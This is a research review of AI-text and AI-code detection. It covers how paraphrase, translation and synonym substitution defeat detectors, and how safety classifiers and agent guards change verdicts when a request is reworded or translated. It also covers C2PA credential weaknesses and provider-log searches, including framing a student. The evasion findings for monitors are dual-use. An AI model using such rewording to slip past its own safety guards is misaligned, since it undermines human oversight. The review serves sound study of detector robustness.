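Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, measured how well detectors work on models they weren't trained on. They had 23 models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT, trained classifiers on the results, and set each classifier to flag 1% of human abstracts. Classifiers trained on the same model's rewrites caught a median of 99.9% of them. Those trained only on the same company's earlier models caught at least 85% of rewrites for 18 of the 20 models that had a predecessor in the study, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

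Those two models also differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary. Across all pairs, the more two models' word frequencies differed, the worse a classifier trained on one performed on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). A model's generation mattered more than which company made it. A classifier trained on a late-2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, while one trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of rewrites by GPT-5.4.

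Training on every model does not fully solve the problem. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 specialised classifiers side by side, the classifiers caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single classifier trained on a mixture of all 23 models' output wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

### Detecting AI code by rewriting it

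Perplexity is much less useful for code, where the next token is often nearly fixed. In *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning*, Ashkenazi, Brenner and colleagues (2025) found little difference between the token probabilities of human and AI code when a model is given only the code. Their detector first estimates the task the code was written for, then scores the code given that task.

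Ye, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering LLM-Generated Code*, took a different approach, in which a meaning-preserving transformation is itself the test:

1. The software removes comments and blank lines from the program.
2. A language model explains what the program does and rewrites it. The software repeats this several times.
3. A second model turns the original and each rewrite into embeddings, and the software averages their cosine similarities.
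4. If the average is above a threshold, the detector reports that AI wrote the program.

The idea is that a model rewriting code changes less of it when the code already follows a model's habits. In one example, the model gave a human-written function that checked the order of a list a new name, new variables and a helper function. When it rewrote an AI-written function for a number sequence, it only condensed the inner loop.

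With eight rewrites, the detector's average AUC was between 0.79 and 0.82 on two sets of Python tasks. The best predictability score had an AUC of 0.67 on one set and 0.63 on the other, and GPTZero did only slightly better than guessing. Ye and colleagues don't report a true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, so their results don't show how many AI-written programs the detector would catch if a user kept false positives low.

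The method did no better than guessing when the team replaced half the names in AI-written programs with meaningless ones. The rewriting model tended to put meaningful names back, which made the rewrite look very different from the program under test. The team suggests restoring meaningful names before testing a program. Correct AI code was also harder to detect than faulty code. The programs came from GPT-4 and older or weaker models, and today's models make fewer mistakes.

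Trained classifiers also have difficulty with code. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes a competition entry that sorts programs into human, AI, mixed and adversarial code (generated to evade detection). Its average F1 was 0.69, compared with 0.25 for guessing, and it did worst on mixed programs, which it often confused with pure AI code. *AICD Bench* (2026) found that detectors generalise poorly to unfamiliar programming languages and models. On its robustness test, even the best classifier did worse than random guessing. Detectors that perform poorly on unfamiliar languages are unlikely to recognise AI code that has been translated into one.

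### Paraphrased and translated prose

Shill and Nandi tested nine research detectors on prose before and after rewriting. They set each detector to flag 1% of unmodified human texts. The table shows the share of AI texts that five of the detectors caught after Dipper paraphrased the texts, and after a program replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms.

| Detector | Design | Unmodified | Paraphrased | Synonyms |
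|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Predictability | 74% | 68% | 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Predictability | 69% | 59% | 22% |
| Average log probability | Predictability | 21% | 6% | 9% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 23% | 19% | 17% |

Synonym substitution reduced detection by Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT (a quicker version of DetectGPT) far more than paraphrase did, although it changed less of the text. AI text consists largely of probable words, and a synonym is usually less probable than the word it replaces. Dipper, the paraphraser, is itself a language model, so it replaces probable words with other probable words. The two trained classifiers' results changed little, but they had caught fewer than a quarter of the AI texts before any changes.

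After the texts were paraphrased, the AUC of Binoculars rose from 0.85 to 0.94, even though fewer AI texts reached the strict threshold for detection. Shill and Nandi explain that paraphrasing made the scores of AI texts more alike, so those that had looked human to the detector could score higher and those that had scored highest could fall below the threshold. The texts came from a 2024 collection, so the results may not hold for current models.

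*Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) reports better results for some trained detectors. The strongest existing one, CoCo, was 92% accurate on paraphrased text and 90% accurate on text translated into another language and back. Simple likelihood scoring stayed below 75%. These accuracies were measured at a single threshold and do not show how the detectors would perform at a false positive rate of 1%.

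Some detectors have more trouble with text that stays in a language other than English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used Binoculars only on English pages because the detector caught only 15% of the AI text in a benchmark of other languages. AI translation also raises the question of what a detector should report when a person wrote the original. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that Pangram's documentation for version 4.1 lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope.

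### Independent tests of commercial detectors

Commercial detectors do much better than most research tools on unaltered text. Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on about 2,000 human passages, from novels to résumés, and on AI versions of the same material. Pangram made almost no errors, while the open-source detector misclassified up to 78% of human text. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), Pangram also ranked first of seven detectors, followed by GPTZero. Epoch AI found that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction.

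Rewritten text is a harder test. Nakajima and Mizuno gave Pangram 3.3.2 the 5,000 human abstracts they had used to set thresholds, and 400 rewritten abstracts from each of the 23 models. It flagged one of the human abstracts, a false positive rate of 0.02%. The share of rewrites that it labelled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. That share also varied by subject, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. Pangram withdrew that version at the end of September 2026, and its successor may do better on the same models. The variation between models is consistent with the European judgement, covered in a later section, that such detection is still immature.

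GPTZero and Originality.ai have weaker published evidence on rewriting. Epoch AI tested imitation of an author's style, not paraphrase. All three products missed 24% to 29% of the imitations of scientific writing, but at most 5% of the imitations of fiction.

### Detecting AI use and naming the model

When ChatGPT paraphrases an essay written by Claude, the result loses many of Claude's stylistic patterns and gains some of ChatGPT's. A detector that only classifies text as AI or human can still be right, but one that identifies the original model may be wrong.

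Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023, *A Ship of Theseus*) observed this with texts by people and six language models. They trained a classifier on unmodified texts to name the author, then tested it on new texts paraphrased by ChatGPT. On news articles, the classifier's F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.26 when the original author counted as the right answer, but only to 0.65 when ChatGPT did. Paraphrasing the texts twice more made little difference.

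Other studies found that much of the original model's signature survives rewriting. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell five chatbots apart. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, did the same with eight models. Both studies used a version of GPT-4o mini to rewrite the text.

| Version of the text | Five chatbots | Eight models |
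|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 97% | 81% |
| Paraphrased | 91% | 72% |
| Translated into Chinese | 92% | – |
| Summarised | 58% | – |
| Paraphrased, with formatting, punctuation and the ends cut away | – | 56% |
| Guessing | 20% | 12.5% |

These two studies conflict with the earlier result mostly because their classifiers were trained on texts rewritten by the same model as the test texts. Every text shared that model's style, so the classifiers could rely on the remaining differences, such as how much detail each chatbot gives. The classifier in *A Ship of Theseus* was trained without any paraphrases. Someone investigating a suspicious essay usually can't match the training texts to it, because they don't know whether a model has rewritten the essay, or which one.

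The investigator also may not know every model that could have written the text. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, their classifier attributed 83% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Attribution is also harder when the model has little freedom in what it writes. In tests by Modarres and colleagues on new kinds of prompt, accuracy was 85% for explanations but only 36% when the models rewrote a given passage. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) shows that rewriting can also deliberately make a text look like the work of a chosen model.

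### False accusations

A low average error rate does not settle a dispute about one text. In October, Emily (2026) raised this issue in *Pangram is not an oracle* after a critic accused the winner of the Caine Prize, an award for African short stories, of using a language model. At the rate Nakajima and Mizuno measured, Pangram would wrongly flag about two of every 10,000 human-written texts, or 11 at the upper end of their margin of error. But they measured it on scientific abstracts, not short stories.

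The result can also depend on how much of a text someone submits. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) describes how Pangram labelled about 300 words of his own essay as entirely AI-written, but labelled the full essay of about 5,000 words, including that passage, as entirely human. Shill and Nandi report that RADAR, a research detector, flagged 61% of 50-word human texts at the threshold where it flagged 1% of full-length ones.

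Perplexity-based detectors may be more likely to wrongly flag non-native writers, whose smaller vocabulary and common phrases make their text more predictable and so more like AI output by this measure. Shill and Nandi cite Liang and others (2023), a different team from the one behind WaterPark, who found false positive rates above 60% on essays from an English test for non-native speakers. Those detectors are now old. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) describes a more recent check, in which a blogger called Cremieux ran Pangram on 150 articles published in the *Pan African Review* before 2024 and it flagged none. This is evidence against a large bias, provided Pangram had not been trained on those articles. But a sample of 150 is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 2%, and it is weak evidence about students writing in a second language.

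Human text can also take on an AI style when a program edits it. When Shill and Nandi tested RADAR on human documents that a program had translated into another language and back, it flagged 37% of them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT was released. Pangram flagged none of the originals. After an AI lightly refined them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero flagged 38%. For refined abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 80% and GPTZero flagged 49%.

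The paper treats these flags as false positives because people wrote the abstracts. Nakajima and Mizuno, whose models rewrote the abstracts more thoroughly, treat a failure to flag as the error. Both can be right, because the first judgment depends on who did the research and writing, and the second on who chose the final words. A university that allows AI proofreading but forbids AI drafting needs to distinguish the two uses, which it can't do from a flag alone.

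Some detectors can label a text "mixed", but this label is less reliable than a plain "AI" label. On admissions essays from before ChatGPT, Isley and colleagues found that Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" counted as a flag. GPTZero's rate rose only a little, but about tenfold when they also accepted less confident results.

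## Safety classifiers and other monitors under rewording

Style detectors rely on traces of how someone produced a text, while safety classifiers are meant to detect harm, which usually survives a faithful rewrite. A rewrite that removes a watermark destroys the evidence the detector needs. But if a classifier flags a dangerous request in English and misses the same request in Swahili, the harm is still present in the text, and the classifier has failed to generalise from its training examples. Better training could in principle correct that, so that the classifier's results no longer depend on wording.

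### How developers train classifiers and where they place them

A classifier can check the user's request, the model's answer, or the actions of an AI agent. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trained classifiers for requests and answers:

1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, while help with obtaining restricted chemicals is not.
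2. A language model generates requests and answers of both kinds.
3. Software creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, among other changes that keep the meaning.
4. The developers fine-tune a language model on the results, together with a large pool of harmless text.

The request classifier reads the whole request. The answer classifier updates its score after every token and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. The answer classifier gives some protection against reworded requests, because a useful answer to a dangerous question must contain much the same information however the question is worded. Together, the two classifiers raised the share of ordinary traffic that the system refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation required by 23.7%.

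Newer systems reduce this computation by running a lightweight check first. One such check, a linear probe, takes the numbers a model computes internally while processing a text, multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that this takes about 377,000 operations per token for one 27-billion-parameter model. Running the model itself takes roughly 54 billion. In a design from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the probe decides a case by itself if the score is above an upper threshold or below a lower one, and passes the cases in between to a language model that requires more computation. According to *Exstill* (2026), a two-stage Anthropic system increases computation by roughly 1%, and it refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

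An agent is a model that uses tools, for example to send emails or make payments. Before each step, an agent guard reads the user's request, the history and the proposed action, and blocks the action if it looks unsafe. Classifiers trained to judge text are not necessarily good at this. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a widely used open classifier from Meta, which flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of the malicious instructions planted in an agent benchmark, with false positive rates of 9% and 10% respectively.

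### Accuracy by language

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on conversations between a user and an assistant. Each conversation came with five to eight rules, and the model had to decide whether the assistant had broken any. The topics came from questions written by 155 professionals in six African countries. The team translated the conversations into ten African languages, first leaving the rules in English and then translating them too. The table gives F1 scores.

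| Model | All in English | Conversation translated | Rules also translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general-purpose) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

PolyGuard was the only one of the 15 that did no worse after translation, but it had already done poorly in English. PolyGuard and Llama Guard apply fixed categories of harm, so they were badly suited to checking these rules in any language. Accuracy also varied between the African languages. With the rules in English, models misclassified 19% of Swahili conversations and 41% of those in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo.

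Some of these errors may come from the translations, since a mistranslated rule can change the correct answer. The team used Google Translate and discarded results with low automatic quality scores, but native speakers checked only 20 samples in each of four languages. Translation may also have affected the results in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), where annotators read all the answers in Korean. A classifier called Qwen Guard agreed with their judgments on 100% of the 50 Korean answers and 70% of the 50 Swahili ones.

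Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, isolated the effect of language better. They took 1,220 steps by AI agents and translated only the user's request, leaving the history, the proposed action and the correct verdict unchanged. In another version they changed only the spacing, to measure how often each guard's verdict varied by chance. Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation changed 1.5% of verdicts in French and 4.4% in Amharic, beyond this chance variation. These effects are much smaller than those in *UbuntuGuard*, probably because most of what the guards read was still in English.

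Some changes were much larger than the averages. One guard blocked 92% of the agent's steps when a request for a hotel recommendation was in Turkish, compared with 12% when it was in English. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps, while some smaller ones missed more attacks. Nemotron Nano 9B caught about 47% of unsafe steps with Amharic requests, but it caught only 54% with English ones, so translation accounts for only a small part of its misses.

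The strongest guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 97.7% of unsafe steps and wrongly blocked 1.2% of safe ones, whatever language the request was in. But it gave the same verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request. It did not need the request in this test, so its stability across languages is little evidence of how well it reads Amharic.

Chatbots' own refusals show a similar divide between stronger and weaker models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older multilingual test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026 and found that the gap between widely and rarely used languages had largely closed for frontier models. But in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), several open models gave unsafe answers to translated prompts 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as to the English originals.

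### Different verdicts on paraphrases

Rewording within English can also change a guard's verdict. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives the example of a guard that scores answers from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). It gave 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations". Both are refusals, but with a threshold of 0.5 the guard would block the second.

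One study paraphrased answers and tested six open guards, two each from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. An answer counted as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases received the opposite label. The flip rate was below 1% for answers that a guard had confidently rated safe, but between 36% and 75%, depending on the guard, for those it had confidently rated unsafe. Flips from unsafe to safe are more dangerous for a monitor because they let through answers that the guard had judged harmful, whether or not that judgment was correct.

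The measure counts an answer as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the label, so guards look less stable than they would on a single rewording. If each paraphrase had a 10% chance of changing the label, an answer with ten independent paraphrases would flip 65% of the time. Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. On a standard test, 64% of the pairs that the filtering model accepted were true paraphrases, although a second filter on its confidence improved this. One published paraphrase changes "Don't let anyone in" to "Prevent any unauthorized access", which would admit anyone with permission.

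Demirkiran and Ernstberger found much smaller effects when they reworded requests in English. Rewording changed at most an additional 1.4% of any general-purpose guard's verdicts. However, they counted each rewording separately and changed only the request, while Pinneri and Louizos changed the text the guard had to judge.

Rewording a monitor's own instructions can also change its ratings. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave a Claude Sonnet model several equivalent descriptions of its role as a safety judge. One set of descriptions consistently led it to rate more answers harmful. There were no human labels to show which set was more accurate.

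### Vulnerability detectors on equivalent code

A vulnerability detector looks for security flaws in code, and an equivalent program has the same flaws. In tests by Hort and colleagues, the detectors VulBERTa and PLBART changed their verdicts 49% of the time, about as often as if they had decided by coin toss. Only four of the 16 transformations could apply to all 2,732 functions in the test set, and these four altered spacing, comments or code that never runs. Some of the others applied to as few as three functions, so the 49% probably reflects mostly trivial edits.

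Other detectors share this weakness to varying degrees. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) applied four structural changes, including converting one kind of loop into another, and most of the models it tested did worse. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern for renaming, reordering and reformatting.

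One response is to show the model less irrelevant code. *LLMxCPG* (2025) uses a graph of a program's structure and data flow to extract the parts that bear on a possible flaw, and a language model judges only those. On one dataset, equivalent rewrites lowered this detector's precision but raised the share of real flaws it caught. It also raised more false alarms, which take programmers time to check but are less dangerous than missed flaws.

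A changed verdict is a mistake only if the flaw is still there. *Beyond True or False* (2026) explains that automatic changes to large real programs can easily alter the flaw itself, so its test uses small, self-contained programs. Two of the researchers marked the lines that caused each flaw, and the software changed only the other lines.

### Self-rewriting malware and Cohen's theorem

Antivirus companies faced this problem decades before language models. Early products searched files for signatures, sequences of bytes copied from known viruses. In 1990, Mark Washburn wrote a virus called 1260 that encrypted most of its code and varied the routine that decrypted it, so its copies had little in common for a signature to match. Simile, a Windows virus from 2002, rewrote its entire code each time it spread, without changing what the code did.

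Antivirus companies responded to encrypted viruses with emulation. The scanner runs a suspicious file inside a simulated computer until the file decrypts itself, then looks for a signature in the decrypted code. This method is less useful against a virus like Simile, whose decrypted code also varies. Scanners therefore also check for suspicious behaviour, such as inserting code into other programs.

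Fred Cohen, who wrote one of the first computer viruses as a student experiment in 1983, proved that perfect virus detection is impossible. Suppose a detector could correctly classify any program as a virus or not. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the result is "not a virus". The detector would be wrong either way, because the program never spreads if it is classified as a virus and does spread if it is classified as harmless. The argument resembles Turing's proof about the halting problem.

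The proof rules out a detector that is right about every program, but it allows one that errs in only one direction. For example, a scanner could block any program unless it can prove that the program won't modify others. This would stop all viruses, along with many legitimate installers and compilers. The proof also doesn't establish how often a detector must be wrong about the programs people actually encounter, because Cohen's contrary program, unlike ordinary software, has to contain the detector it defeats.

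### Training on more wordings

Pinneri and Louizos trained their six guards to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score, using no new human labels. The average flip rate fell by 45% to 81%. Accuracy on a separate test with human labels rose by one to three percentage points for five guards and was almost unchanged for the sixth.

When the target score was the average of the paraphrases' scores, flips became even rarer, but accuracy fell because the guards drifted towards calling everything safe, however it was worded. The successful method chose a target according to how the scores were spread, usually on the cautious side. Even with this method, the two ShieldGemma guards gave more consistent verdicts after training but were right only 49% of the time. The improvement was also uneven on unfamiliar styles such as legal jargon and pirate talk. For the larger Granite Guardian, flips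 among answers it had confidently rated safe rose from 19% to 27%.

Translated training data produced larger gains. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) translated an English training set from NVIDIA into eight languages. The resulting guard had an average F1 of 81.7 across nine languages and eight sets of test results, compared with 64.2 for an English-trained guard built on the same kind of model. Adapting the examples to local cultures, adding more training data and filtering out bad translations raised the average to 84.2.

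Most of the benefit came from the first few languages. On one set of requests in 17 languages, F1 was 79.1 after training on two languages, 84.3 after four and 85.3 after twelve. But training on a few languages may not be enough to cover the rest. When Abdullahi and colleagues tested CultureGuard on African languages it had not been trained on, its F1 was about 20 points lower than in English.

To address this problem, Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, sorted 100 languages into eight groups by how similarly a multilingual model represents them, then trained a small classifier on 13 languages drawn from all eight groups, including Swahili. The classifier did better than other guards of its size, though the tests in other languages relied on machine translation.

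Adding translations to the training data can lead a guard to treat a rare language itself as a warning sign if most of the examples in that language are harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware, uses both harmful and harmless examples in each of 46 languages. It also pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject in similar words. These pairs teach the classifier that similar wording can call for different verdicts, whereas paraphrases teach it to keep the same verdict when only the wording changes. In the company's own tests on seven benchmarks, its smaller model missed 9.5% of harmful requests and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones.

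### Bringing the input to a standard form

A developer can translate each text into English before classifying it, rather than train the classifier on every language. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) compared this approach with a multilingual classifier for abusive language. Translation helped more in languages with plenty of training data and where the translations were better, so it helps least in the languages that classifiers handle worst. It also adds a delay, and it fails if the translation system refuses harmful text. Joshi and colleagues chose Google's translation service partly because language models sometimes did this.

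A tool can remove comments, unused statements and unusual spacing from code before a detector checks it. This would undo many of the trivial changes that misled the detectors in the study by Hort and colleagues. Deeper restructuring is harder to undo, as the plagiarism tool Nocte showed with programs that GPT-4 had rewritten.

Another defence checks several wordings instead of choosing one. *SFCoT* (2026) monitors the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. When the safety of a step is unclear, the software generates several paraphrases of it, scores each one and averages the results. If the scores vary too much, it intervenes. For instance, scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 might pass, while 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 would not, although both sets have the same average. Each paraphrase requires an extra evaluation, so the system does this only for unclear steps. As with other methods that use paraphrases,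 the scores may disagree because one paraphrase changed the meaning.

### Judging behaviour instead of text

A monitor can avoid much of the problem by looking at what a program or agent does. Antivirus companies run a suspicious file in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and record its actions. Renaming a variable does not change which files a program opens. But a sandbox shows only what the program does during the run. The Simile virus displayed its message only on certain dates, so a run on any other day would not have revealed the message.

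Agents are easier to monitor in one respect, because a monitor can check each real action before it happens. This can take a lot of computing power. OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra models outside the company and, according to *Exstill*, describes the computing power required as significant.

The Gemini guard's results without the user's request suggest that a guard can rely on actions and their history alone. In that benchmark, though, the history repeated most of the request's important words in 60% of steps, so removing the request often removed little information. Other cases depend entirely on the request. For example, a $500 payment to a stranger may be theft or an errand for the user, and a guard that ignores the request to avoid being misled by its wording cannot distinguish the two.

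## Signed metadata and provider logs

Signed metadata and provider logs do not depend on wording, but someone still has to link the record to the text in question.

### How a content credential works

The main standard for signed metadata comes from C2PA, a coalition whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. It calls the signed record a content credential. Suppose that the committee's press office publishes its sentence about the postponed vote as a PDF. The software would create a credential as follows:

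1. It writes several statements about the file, called assertions, such as when the office made it and whether AI was involved.
2. It runs the file's bytes through a cryptographic hash function, which produces a short number. In practice, nobody can find a different file that gives the same number. This hash becomes another assertion.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key. A certificate states who holds that key.
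4. It embeds the credential in the PDF. The hash skips this part of the file, because a credential can't contain a hash of itself.

According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, a checker first validates the signature and the certificate, then each assertion. It also recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the signed one. If every check passes, the hashed part of the file has not changed since it was signed. Anyone can do this, because checking a signature requires only a public key. Anthropic therefore offers a free public checker for Claude's credentials, but it limits its watermark detector to eligible organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers.

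C2PA's checks establish only who signed a credential's assertions and whether anyone has altered them since, so a valid credential can still contain false assertions.

### Losing the link without forging anything

Changing one word of the press office's PDF changes its hash, so the check fails. Someone would need the office's private key to make the altered file look genuine. Separating the text from its credential is much easier, because anyone can copy the sentence into an email. The email then has no credential, though the original PDF is still valid.

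Images have the same problem. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that recompressing a picture or converting it to another format invalidates the hash even if the picture looks the same.

C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the credential online and retrieve it using a watermark or a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a number computed from the content that changes only slightly when the content changes slightly. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), recommends combining credentials with watermarks for images, audio and video. For text, the watermark would have to survive rewriting, which raises the problems described in earlier sections.

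An editing program that supports credentials can also sign the new version of a file and list the old one as an "ingredient". This preserves the file's history only if the person editing it uses such a program and wants to keep the record.

### Credentials in plain text

PDFs and Word documents can store signed metadata separately from their text, but plain text, such as a chat message, is only a sequence of characters. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard defines a way to embed the metadata in the text itself. It converts each byte of the metadata into one of 256 variation selectors, invisible characters that normally select a form of the character before them. Because the selectors are part of the text, they can survive copying and pasting.

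Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, explain that this way of embedding metadata in text breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character. They think it probably won't disrupt searching or display. But Unicode's experts objected to an earlier proposal for marking AI text with invisible control characters, because such characters can interfere with text processing and the information belongs in a structured format.

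Version 2.4 also covers web pages and structured text, according to the *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. In source code, the credential can go in a comment (*c2pa_structured_text*), and deleting that comment removes the credential.

Plain text can now carry a credential, but none of these methods keeps it valid when someone paraphrases or otherwise changes the text. Someone who retypes the committee's sentence leaves out the invisible characters. Even if the characters survive, the new words no longer match the signed hash.

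### Problems with current checkers

The cryptography behind these credentials is well tested, but in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues found serious weaknesses in how C2PA uses it. C2PA's rules do not require checkers to look for revoked certificates. After someone showed how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. One of Adobe's checkers still reported the image's signature as valid, another company's checker reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

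Some weaknesses let a person change what a reader sees without breaking the signature. The team replaced the timestamp on a signed image. They also altered the location recorded by a Google Pixel 10 Pro, which had stored that location outside the hashed part of the file.

Credentials can also stop working when nobody has changed the file. An image from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, even though American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Most of these problems look fixable, but the researchers report that version 2.4 of C2PA, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

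### Searching a provider's log

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues introduced the Dipper paraphraser and the idea of searching a provider's log for paraphrased text. The provider stores everything its model writes. To check a text, software compares it with every record and reports a match if the highest similarity score exceeds a threshold.

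They compared texts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. In a second method, they used BM25, a standard search formula that gives more weight to rare words, to find the closest record, and then measured how many words the two texts shared.

In the largest test, the log held 15 million passages from a model trained on either Project Gutenberg books or Wikipedia. The table shows the share of Dipper's paraphrases that BM25 traced to the log while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts.

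| Records in the log | Book passages | Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| 15 million | 97.3% | 80.4% |

In a smaller test on GPT-2 answers, BM25 detected 97.8% of the heaviest paraphrases, compared with 55.8% for a green-list detector. With only 20 words to search for, BM25 detected fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases. Its detection rate rose with length and levelled off at about 50 words.

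The search for "the same meaning" worked better with BM25, which matches shared words, than with embeddings. Dipper evidently left enough distinctive words in place for this to work. A more thorough rewriter might keep too few, and a German translation would share few words with an English record. Finding the translation would require embeddings that work across languages, which raise the difficulties with measuring meaning that Frias found.

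### Repeated paraphrase and planted records

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested the method on 1,000 AI-written news passages. It detected nearly all of them after one paraphrase by Dipper, but accuracy fell below about 60% after five successive paraphrases.

*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, raises the question of whether such failures occur because the search misses a faithful paraphrase or because the text no longer means the same thing. Human raters in a study by Sadasivan and colleagues judged that 70% of Dipper's paraphrases preserved the content well after one round and 61% after five, which suggests that both may happen. But these were paraphrases of another model's output, so the ratings cannot show which of the missed passages had changed meaning.

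If someone asks ChatGPT to paraphrase an essay by Claude, OpenAI's log will contain the paraphrase word for word, if OpenAI keeps one. Paraphrasing evades a log search only if the person uses a service that keeps no log or runs a model privately. Whoever checks the essay would have to query every provider, because each log covers only that company's models.

A log can also incriminate an innocent author. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that anyone with a copy of a student's essay can frame the student by asking the chatbot to paraphrase it. The paraphrase enters the log, and a search then matches it to the student's original. This worked in every case they tried. A student who asks a chatbot to polish a finished draft would create the same evidence by accident. Storing the prompts too would help, because a prompt containing the essay would show that it existed before the chatbot's version.

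Famous texts cause a similar problem. If a model reproduces the Gettysburg Address from memory, a later search would report Lincoln's speech as the model's output. Krishna and colleagues suggest also searching the training data to identify such cases.

### How false matches grow with the log

Every additional record is another chance of a false match. If an unrelated record matches a text with probability p, a search of N records returns Np false matches on average. With a probability of one in a billion and ten billion records, the average is ten. If the matches are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which here is more than 99.99%, so the search would flag almost every human text.

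| Records | Average false matches at one in a billion | Human texts flagged | Match probability needed to flag only 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 0.015 | 1.5% | 1 in 1.5 billion |
| 1 billion | 1 | 63% | 1 in 100 billion |
| 10 billion | 10 | over 99.99% | 1 in 1 trillion |

By this arithmetic, the threshold that Krishna and colleagues used for 15 million records would produce about seven false matches per text in a log of ten billion. They estimated that ChatGPT received two billion visits a month in 2023, so a log with one record per visit would reach ten billion records in five months. A provider could raise the threshold, but the search would miss more paraphrases. This tradeoff is probably why detection on Wikipedia passages fell as the log grew.

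Krishna and colleagues are optimistic about searching provider logs because search engines already handle more than 100 billion web pages. Speed and storage do seem manageable. They estimated that a month of ChatGPT's output in 2023 would take up five terabytes, about as much as a portable hard disk holds. But a false match in a log could lead to an accusation, so it is more serious than an irrelevant search result, which a user can ignore.

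Real matches are not independent. A short reply declining an invitation could resemble thousands of records, while a long account of an unusual event might resemble none. False matches would therefore cluster in common phrases, short answers and answers to popular essay questions. Translations are also prone to false matches, because two competent translations of the same sentence are often similar.

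Krishna and colleagues suggest searching only the records from the period when the text was probably written. If the ten billion records cover five months, a two-week window would contain about 900 million. That lowers the average number of false matches from ten to 0.9, but the search would still flag about 60% of human texts at the same threshold. The window would help most with a long text and a much stricter threshold.

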